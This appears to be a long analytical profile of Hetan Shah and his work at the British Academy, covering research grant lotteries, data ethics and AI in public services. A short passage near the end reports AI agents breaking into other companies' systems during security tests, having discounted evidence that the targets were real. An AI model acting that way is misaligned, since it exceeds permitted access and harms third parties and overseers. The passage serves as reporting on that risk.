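The academy also built up an Early Career Researcher Network, which by March 2026 had 9,315 members in nine regional groups covering the whole UK. Its events had drawn more than 6,000 attendees that year. The network gave more intensive help to far fewer people, making 45 seed grants from 232 applications, setting up 31 mentoring pairs, and taking 62 researchers into the first year of a leadership programme. Wellcome, a charity that funds health research, has promised £5 million over three years to support the network.

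The academy launched Researchers at Risk as an emergency scheme on 27 March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its partners were the other national academies and the Council for At-Risk Academics (Cara), a charity that helps scholars escape danger. The British Academy (2022) announced £3 million from the government and £500,000 from the Nuffield Foundation to let researchers continue their work at British institutions for up to two years.

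A full fellowship is worth about £74,000, or £37,000 a year, according to the British Academy's *Researchers at Risk Fellowships*, so the first £3.5 million would have paid for about 47 people. By the scheme's first anniversary, in April 2023, it had brought 177 Ukrainian academics and 200 dependants to Britain, according to Research Professional News' *Scheme has helped over 170 war refugee researchers to continue their work*. Their subjects ranged from Egyptology to cybersecurity, well beyond the academy's own disciplines. In November, The Moscow Times (2023) reported that the government had contributed £13 million, almost exactly what 177 full fellowships would cost. It also reported that Cara had directly helped 30 Ukrainian academics since the invasion, so the joint scheme had multiplied the number reaching Britain.

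A fellow from a law university in Ukraine said in the British Academy's *177 Ukrainian academics awarded Researchers at Risk Fellowships in one year* that the scheme let researchers work "without worrying about how to survive". The academy had hoped to open the scheme to people from other countries, but it was still limited to Ukrainians in November 2023. The first two-year fellowships ended in 2024, while the war continued.

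### Small grants by lottery

The academy's most unusual change under Shah came in 2022, when it began awarding its smallest grants by partial randomisation, a lottery among the applications that reviewers have judged good enough to fund. These grants pay up to £10,000 towards the expenses of a research project lasting up to two years. In *The British Academy is trialling a new, fairer method* (2022), Simon Swain, then the academy's vice-president for research, described how the lottery would work.

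1. Fellows read each application and decide whether it meets a quality threshold, much as they did before.
2. Applications below the threshold drop out.
3. The academy draws the winners at random from the rest, giving each the same chance.

If ten people apply, six pass and there is money for two grants, a draw gives each of the six a one in three chance, however much the fellows admired the proposal. If the fellows ranked the six instead, the top two would win, but the draw picks both of them only one time in 15.

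The real proportions are close to these. In the 2025-26 awards, the British Academy made 244 grants from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19 per cent. In earlier rounds, about 60 per cent of applicants passed the threshold. Unsuccessful applicants can try again. Someone who passes the threshold every time, with a one in three chance in each draw, has about a 70 per cent chance of winning at least once in three attempts.

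Swain expected the lottery to save time for assessors and for applicants, who would no longer have to keep polishing a proposal that was already good enough. He also thought it would reduce the influence of unconscious bias. Applicants would get feedback for the first time, which would help them decide whether to reapply.

#### Who applied and who won

The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reported 1,702 applications in the first two rounds, 32 per cent more than in the previous year, and cautioned that later results might differ. Applications continued to grow, and the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reported over 1,100 in the latest round, compared with about 600 before the change. Shah had given figures for all non-white researchers over the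 first four rounds to Times Higher Education for its *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

| Group | Share of applications, before and after | Share of awards, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% → 19% | 11% → 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% → 4% | 2% → 3% |
| All non-white researchers (first four rounds) | 25% → 35% | 19% → 34% |

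Much of the change came from who applied. At their pre-lottery success rate relative to other applicants, Asian and Asian British researchers would have won 16 per cent of the awards with their 19 per cent of applications. They won 17 per cent, so a larger pool of applicants accounts for nearly all of their gain. It accounts for about half of the gain for non-white researchers as a whole. Ethnicity plays no part in the draw, so any remaining gap between applications and awards must come from the fellows' decisions at the threshold or from luck.

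Shah told Times Higher Education that he had not expected this, and put it down to a "signalling effect", in which people who had previously ruled themselves out saw the academy do something radical and decided to apply. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, tested whether the lottery had changed who applied. They compared the small grants with two academy fellowship schemes, before and after the switch, to account for any general rise in demand for academy money. They found about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionately large rise among Asian and British Asian researchers.

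Their comparison makes it likely that the new system caused the increase, but it cannot show that the lottery itself attracted applicants. The academy had also promised feedback and a lighter application process, and either could have attracted them. Emond works for the academy, and Barnett is one of the two outside academics evaluating the trial.

The extra applications also make it harder to save assessors' time. With 1,100 applications instead of 600, fellows would have to spend about 45 per cent less time on each to keep their total workload the same. Heads of funding bodies that had tried lotteries conceded in Times Higher Education's *Reputation risks of lotteries for research grants inhibit funders* (2021) that the savings were "negligible".

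#### The objection to lotteries

The main objection is that a simple lottery can fund a weaker proposal and reject a clearly stronger one. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) makes this point about funders that draw lots among proposals above a threshold, including the British Academy.

The usual defence of lotteries is that reviewers cannot rank good proposals reliably. Golberg (2022) writes that strong applications can be so different, especially when a funder covers many disciplines, that they cannot be ranked dependably. On this view, luck already affected who was funded, and a lottery only makes that open. Shah gave another reason, telling Times Higher Education that projects which "go against the stream" were more likely to win support in a lottery. A panel looking for agreement might well mark such projects down.

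The reply is convincing for proposals of similar quality, but less so when well over half of all applications go into the draw, because so large a group probably includes some that nearly every reviewer would rank above the rest. A funder could award grants to those few outright and draw lots for the others, but that would bring back some of the ranking, with the work and opportunity for bias that the academy wanted to avoid. For grants of £10,000, meant partly for pilot studies, an occasional bad draw seems acceptable, but it would be much harder to defend for a fellowship on which someone's career depends.

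The academy has extended the trial to 2028 to see what the research produces. It reports an average of 2.5 publications per award so far, but without a comparable figure for grants made under the old system, this doesn't show whether quality has changed. The lottery will be more useful for measuring what a small grant does for a career, because only chance separates the winners from the other applicants who passed, and researchers can compare the two groups later.

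### What the academy asks of government

The British Academy's *Autumn budget 2026* (2026) sets out its current requests to ministers:

- Protect the £22.6 billion for research and development in the 2025 spending review, and put more into research that has no immediate practical aim, in every discipline.
- Give universities a long-term funding settlement.
- Commit as soon as possible to joining Framework Programme 10, the EU's next research programme, without taking the cost out of existing research budgets.
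- Keep the UK attractive to researchers from abroad, including through competitive visas.
- Strengthen education and research in every region.

The case for helping universities rests partly on a forecast by the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, that nearly half of providers will be in deficit. It also rests on the academy's maps of "cold spots", where students can no longer study a particular subject within commuting distance of home. Shah says in the annual report that the Education Select Committee has taken up this work. This partly answers Walker's doubt about clout, because the academy had found something specific that MPs could use.

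The submission's claim that every £1 of public investment in higher education generates £14 for the economy is less useful, because the figure is an average over everything universities do. The Treasury cannot tell from it what an additional £1 would generate.

The academy has a direct interest in the outcome because its main government grant is frozen in cash terms for 2026-27, and will then rise by 4 per cent the next year and 2 per cent in each of the two years after that. Its president, Susan Smith, wants it to become more financially independent. Private supporters promised £6.1 million in 2025-26, much less than the government contributes. The academy also hires out its London headquarters, which it finished refurbishing in 2024. The company that runs this business lost £240,000 in 2025-26, although it also paid the academy £931,000 towards running costs, and the trustees expect it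 to return to profit the following year.

### Other posts and honours

Parliament appointed Shah to the board of the National Audit Office in 2024. The office audits government departments and reports to Parliament on whether they spend public money well. The board oversees its strategy and budget, but the comptroller and auditor general, who heads the office, makes audit judgements independently. Shah also chairs Our World in Data, a non-profit that publishes long-run data online about global problems such as poverty and disease.

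His university posts are part-time. He was a visiting senior research fellow at the Policy Institute at King's College London and had become a visiting professor there by November 2019. He is a fellow of Birkbeck, his old college, and York St John University gave him an honorary degree in 2023.

In July 2026, the Data Science Institute at the London School of Economics made Shah a visiting professor in practice, his newest post. Universities generally use that title for people whose expertise comes from work outside academia. LSE's *Hetan Shah, Chief Executive of the British Academy, joins DSI* (2026) explains that he will support the institute as it grows into a "Global Institute for Technology and Society". Shah said that AI would serve the public interest only if social scientists helped to examine it.

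## The Ada Lovelace Institute and his arguments about data and AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute grew out of a workshop on big data that the Royal Statistical Society held while Shah was running it. Participants wanted to know where an organisation could turn for guidance on the ethics of using data, and the society proposed a national council for data ethics. The government took up the idea and later set up its own Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, funded the Ada Lovelace Institute as a body independent of government. According to Computer Weekly's *£5m Ada Lovelace Institute launched to look into data ethics*, the foundation set aside £5 million over five years and consulted a group of partners before the launch. These included the Royal Statistical Society and the British Academy, where Shah worked next.

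LSE fairly credits Shah with having "helped to found" the institute, since he led one of the partner organisations, though the Nuffield Foundation decided to create it and provided the money. In December 2018, after an open recruitment, he became one of the first four board members appointed under the chair, Sir Alan Wilson. The foundation's *First board members appointed to lead Ada Lovelace Institute* names the others as the social entrepreneur Alix Dunn, the political scientist Helen Margetts and the philosopher Huw Price.

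Wilson retired in February 2020, the month Shah started at the British Academy. Shah, by then vice chair, served as interim chair until the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall took over on 1 June, according to the University of Southampton (2020). He remained vice chair until 2022, though a biography from Cambridge's Bennett School still lists him in the role.

In *Our Strategy 2019–2020* (2020), the Ada Lovelace Institute describes itself as a "deliberative body" as well as a research institute. In a deliberation, members of the public hear evidence, question experts and work out recommendations together. In 2020 the institute brought together 50 people as the Citizens' Biometrics Council to consider facial recognition and other technologies that identify people from their bodies or behaviour. After hearing from specialists with different views, the council's members called for stronger laws,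 an independent body to oversee the technology and minimum standards for its design and use.

Many people who answer opinion polls have barely thought about the subject, whereas the council's members had thought about it hard. But 50 people cannot represent the whole country, as a poll can. The organisers also choose which experts the members hear, and no minister has to act on the result. Shah has recommended this kind of exercise ever since.

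### Trustworthiness before trust

Shah's early writing on the subject was about trust in data. In *How do we maintain public trust in data innovation?*, an article for the Higher Education Statistics Agency from around 2016, he drew on the society's polling on the data trust deficit and suggested remedies. He wanted organisations to take data ethics seriously, and welcomed watchdogs and fact-checkers that exposed bad numbers. He also wanted schools to teach more people to handle figures, and government to open up more data, as Transport for London had done, letting developers build apps that showed when the next bus was due.

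In *Algorithmic accountability*, Shah (2018) turned to algorithms and argued that machine learning needs a "licence to operate" from the public, based on trustworthiness. The distinction between trust and trustworthiness comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, a former president of the British Academy. Trust is an attitude people have towards a person or institution, while trustworthiness is a quality of that person or institution, which O'Neill breaks down into honesty, competence and reliability. Because people can trust a fraudster, an institution needs to work on being trustworthy rather than merely campaign to be trusted.

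According to Khan (2020), in *Research summary*, Shah wanted developers to test a model on several datasets before using it, then monitor whether its results differed between groups of people. He wanted those affected by a decision to be able to challenge it and get redress. He thought publishing the model would be of limited help. For example, a program for sorting job applications might never use ethnicity but still reject more people from one ethnic group because it uses postcodes. Comparing its decisions across groups would reveal this more easily than reading its code. Shah also wanted every regulator, not only the data regulators, to prepare for algorithms, and public bodies to bargain harder when companies asked for their data.

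These measures could make a system deserve trust without making people trust it, since few people can check an algorithm for themselves. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, which reviews research on AI in public services, includes Shah's measures in a long list and notes that the researchers proposing such measures foresee obstacles to raising citizens' trust. Those obstacles matter for Shah's argument because a social licence, the public acceptance that a technology needs in practice, depends on people's beliefs about the technology as well as on the facts.

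### Care.data and GM food

Shah's favourite cautionary example is care.data, an NHS England scheme to copy patients' records from GP practices and link them with hospital data. Researchers could have seen, for example, whether people taking a particular drug were later admitted to hospital. NHS England announced the scheme by leaflet and left it to patients to opt out. Many people did not remember getting a leaflet, and doctors and privacy campaigners complained that it was unclear which companies could obtain the data. NHS England paused the scheme in February 2014 and closed it in 2016.

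In 2016 Shah called care.data "badly executed". Ten years later he blamed a lack of public engagement and an assumption that the benefits were too obvious to need discussing. That explanation is incomplete. In 2015 the NHS's central data body admitted that it had not acted on the opt-outs of up to 700,000 patients, and consultation would not have made up for that. Care.data is therefore better evidence for Shah's point about trustworthiness than for his point about engagement.

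During the pandemic in 2020, British researchers built OpenSAFELY, which analyses GP records where they are stored, so that researchers never see an individual's file. It also publishes a log of every analysis. OpenSAFELY met little of the opposition that ended care.data, partly because of emergency rules and public goodwill, but also because its design gave critics less to object to.

His other precedent is genetically modified (GM) food. British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled GM tomato purée in 1996, and it sold well. Opposition grew when unlabelled GM soya arrived in processed food, soon after the BSE crisis had made people doubt official assurances about food safety. By 1999 the main supermarkets were removing GM ingredients. The purée's sales support Shah's argument, because shoppers accepted the technology when they knew about it and had a choice.

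GM food is an awkward case for the idea that trustworthiness earns public acceptance. Major scientific reviews have found the approved products as safe to eat as conventional food, yet the public rejected them. In his 2018 paper, Shah contrasts GM with stem cell research, which he thinks advanced quickly because scientists discussed it carefully with the public. But stem cell research also offered the prospect of cures, while GM food had little benefit for shoppers, so public dialogue may not explain the difference.

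Talking to the public does not guarantee its approval either. The government held a national debate, "GM Nation?", in 2003, and most of the people who returned its feedback forms were hostile to GM crops. They had chosen to take part, and the debate came years after the backlash, so it is weak evidence of what earlier engagement could have achieved. Still, Shah's assurance that the public is often more supportive than policymakers assume will not always hold, and a government that consults people seriously has to be prepared for them to say no.

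The AI company DeepMind (2018) also used these two examples in a post, calling them "public trust traps", and added its own data-sharing agreement with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. Care.data is much closer than the GM example to AI in public services, which also depends on personal records. A shopper who dislikes GM soya can buy something else, but someone claiming benefits cannot choose a department that does not use algorithms.

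### Access to government data

Shah still supports data sharing despite his concern about trust. On 9 November 2023 he told MPs that independent researchers could do far more if government linked its datasets and made them easier to access. His examples in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) go well beyond official statistics: the Royal Mail's file of British postcodes and addresses, departmental archives, private companies' data, and the International Energy Agency's figures, which governments help to fund but people must pay to use.

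The Office for National Statistics was then considering whether to replace the ten-yearly census with records that government departments already hold. Shah proposed four tests for the change. It should improve statistics and not just save money. The records should be good enough for small areas and for people who rarely deal with public services. Historians should be able to use them in future. The records should also stay stable. Statisticians had hoped to count children from child benefit records, for example, but these became less useful when the government changed the policy in 2013. The UK Statistics Authority has since recommended a full census for 2031.

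Shah also wanted ministers to publish the "chain of reasoning and evidence" behind each policy, and complained that only 8 per cent of government spending on major projects had been robustly evaluated. The Labour MP Lloyd Russell-Moyle objected that this assumed governments decide things rationally, when many decisions are political. Gemma Tetlow of the Institute for Government, giving evidence with Shah, replied that a minister can choose a political aim and still show evidence that the policy will achieve it. That seems right. Officials could write the reasoning after the minister has decided, but publishing it would at least let outside experts check it.

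### The exchange with Tony Blair

Days after Labour won the July 2024 election, Tony Blair urged the new government to embrace AI, calling it the biggest technological revolution since the Industrial Revolution. The Independent reported that he presented it as a way out of low growth, high taxes and high debt, because it could make public services better and more efficient. If Blair is right, delay means that patients wait longer than they need to and taxpayers keep paying for work that software could do.

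Blair also claimed that AI could do 40 per cent of public-sector work. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) objected that the figure came from ChatGPT, which his institute had used to judge which tasks AI could do. AI has improved a lot since then, so the true share may well be higher. But the estimate is of what software could do in principle, and a department saves money only if it manages to reorganise its work.

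In *Tony Blair is wrong*, his reply in the New Statesman, Shah (2024) argued that public services are complex systems with old computers and poorly linked data, and that Britain has a long record of failed IT projects. One in five people in households with incomes under £25,000 never use the internet, so a Labour government could miss the people it most wants to help. Shah advised starting with dull back-office work and leaving high-stakes decisions until later. He also wanted schools, councils and NHS trusts to buy technology together and to remember that companies want the state's data.

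One of his examples needs more context. The Department for Work and Pensions had used an algorithm to flag high-risk benefit claims, and two-thirds of those it flagged were legitimate. Whether this is a poor result depends on how common bad claims are. If one claim in ten were wrong, ten random checks would find one bad claim on average, while ten checks of flagged claims would find more than three. In that case, the main concern is how the department treats the people whose legitimate claims are flagged. A quick check does little harm, but stopping someone's payments during an investigation could lead to them losing their home.

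Shah's distinction between back-office work and high-stakes decisions is also the best answer to Blair on delay. When a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, waiting is probably worse than trying, and Shah would let those uses go ahead. The balance changes when a mistake can ruin someone, as when the Post Office prosecuted its branch managers on evidence from faulty accounting software. Walsh (2026), in *Shoehorning AI into politics is the worst idea imaginable*, quotes Blair as saying that there is "no point in debating" whether the AI revolution is good or bad. Shah can accept that, because his argument is about which uses should come first and on what terms.

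### AI in the health service

Shah applied the argument to the NHS in the Health Foundation's annual REAL lecture on 13 February 2025, a month after the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan. *How do we make a success of Artificial Intelligence in health?* (Shah, 2025) summarises the lecture. He warned that adding AI to failing services would not work, and that the NHS often needs to make better use of technology it already has. He also warned that AI might favour what is easy to measure over relationships and community. But he hoped that AI could help to shift the service towards prevention and give patients more power.

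His most practical proposal was for one central body to evaluate each tool for everybody. NHS trusts were each testing the same products, while companies issued hyped press releases and newspapers reported the failures. Healthcare Management's *Missing parts* quotes Shah as saying that this "one and done" approach would also stop the "over evaluation" of useful tools that carry little risk.

Central evaluation would save a great deal of repeated work, but a tool that reads scans well in one hospital may do worse in another with different machines or patients, and companies often update their models. It would therefore need to be combined with local monitoring, much as Shah had recommended for algorithms in 2018. Another problem is that people who understand the technology well enough to spot a bad deal can earn far more elsewhere, and Shah admitted he had no easy answer to this.

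The lecture also showed a tension in his views on data. Digital Health's *AI can’t just be overlaid on a failing health service* (2025) reports him as saying that the government needed to "solve the issue" of GPs being data controllers, meaning each practice is legally responsible for how its patients' records are used. This makes linking records slow, but it also gives patients a doctor they know who can object on their behalf, and GPs were among those who resisted care.data. If the government removed this safeguard, it would need to replace it with something at least as trustworthy.

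### The 2026 essay

Shah made his fullest case in *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences* (Shah, 2026), an essay written in September 2026 for UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research. The essay begins with a survey from King's College London, produced by two institutes, including the Policy Institute, where Shah is a visiting professor. The polling firm Opinium questioned 2,000 people aged 16 and over across the UK from 16 to 22 April 2026. *AI and the Future of Work* (Policy Institute at King's College London, 2026) gives the full results, including two that Shah leaves out, on avoiding AI and on using it.

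| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| I am afraid of AI | 41% | 28% |
| AI is positive for humanity | 24% | 39% |
| I would rather avoid technologies based on AI | 48% | 22% |
| I will use AI in the future | 43% | 26% |

Shah takes the fear as a sign that AI could lose its social licence, as GM food did. The last row complicates this, because many people expect to use a technology they dislike. Two researchers at King's College London differ on what the public wants. In the university's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), Elena Simperl says people are asking for AI to be done better, not for it to slow down, while Bobby Duffy thinks their instinct is to move more carefully. Duffy has the stronger evidence, since 66 per cent wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development.

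#### Adoption and capability

Shah borrows an argument from the historian David Edgerton, who holds that people overestimate invention and underestimate adoption. The German army of the Second World War, for example, is famous for its tanks but relied on hundreds of thousands of horses. Shah concludes that what AI can do is no longer the hardest part. In his view the harder problems now lie in deployment, in institutions and in whether the public sees the technology as legitimate.

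The King's College London survey gives him some support. Of the 506 employers surveyed, 92 per cent already used AI in some part of their organisation and 86 per cent reported higher productivity, yet 47 per cent of workers who used AI said it made no real difference to how well they did their jobs. Powerful tools can evidently spread quickly without everyone benefiting much. But employers named errors and bias most often as a barrier to wider use, at 35 per cent, ahead of cost and a lack of skills, so reliability is still partly a technical problem.

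Shah mentions AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) "hacking into other companies" and links to OpenAI's account of one such incident. He presents these cases as a cause of public concern and does not discuss why they happened or what they might mean for more extreme risks.

Some recent security incidents do not fit neatly into Shah's contrast between capability and deployment. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four break-ins by the company's own models during security tests. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, which was a failure of deployment. But the models also pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Better institutions can contain such behaviour, but changing it takes technical research, which becomes more necessary as models become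 more capable. Shah is right that capability is no longer the main obstacle in many uses, but his list of hard problems omits the problem of controlling the models.

#### Who gains, and who should pay for the research

Shah cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that the gains from technology do not automatically spread. In the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, British output per worker rose much faster than wages. Acemoglu's explanation is that machines weaken workers' bargaining position when they only replace workers, and strengthen it when they create new tasks. He also argues that laws and institutions influence which kind of machine gets built. In the King's College London survey, only 7 per cent of the public expected AI's economic benefits to be shared fairly, and 65 per cent thought they would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies.

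Those figures record what people expect and are not evidence of what will happen. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations in the second half of the 20th century, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. But cheaper services are little comfort to someone who has lost their income, so Acemoglu's question remains.

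Shah wants researchers in the humanities and social sciences to help answer it. The British Academy has a programme on what would make a "good digital society", including public services that give their users a stronger voice. With the Arts and Humanities Research Council, it has also placed Innovation Fellows in government, some of them in the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Shah also proposes that funders of AI research reserve a share of that money for "the human questions". He does not say how large the share should be, and the academy represents the disciplines that would receive the money.

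The Human Genome Project offers a precedent. Its American funders set aside 3 per cent and later 5 per cent of their budgets for ethical, legal and social research. The money built up a new academic field, but critics complained that it had little influence on policy. A protected budget can separate the researchers it funds from the people building the technology, which would produce something close to the "ethics bolt on" that Shah says he does not want. Fellows who work inside the AI Security Institute are less likely to be isolated in this way, because they can raise questions while their colleagues are still designing a test.
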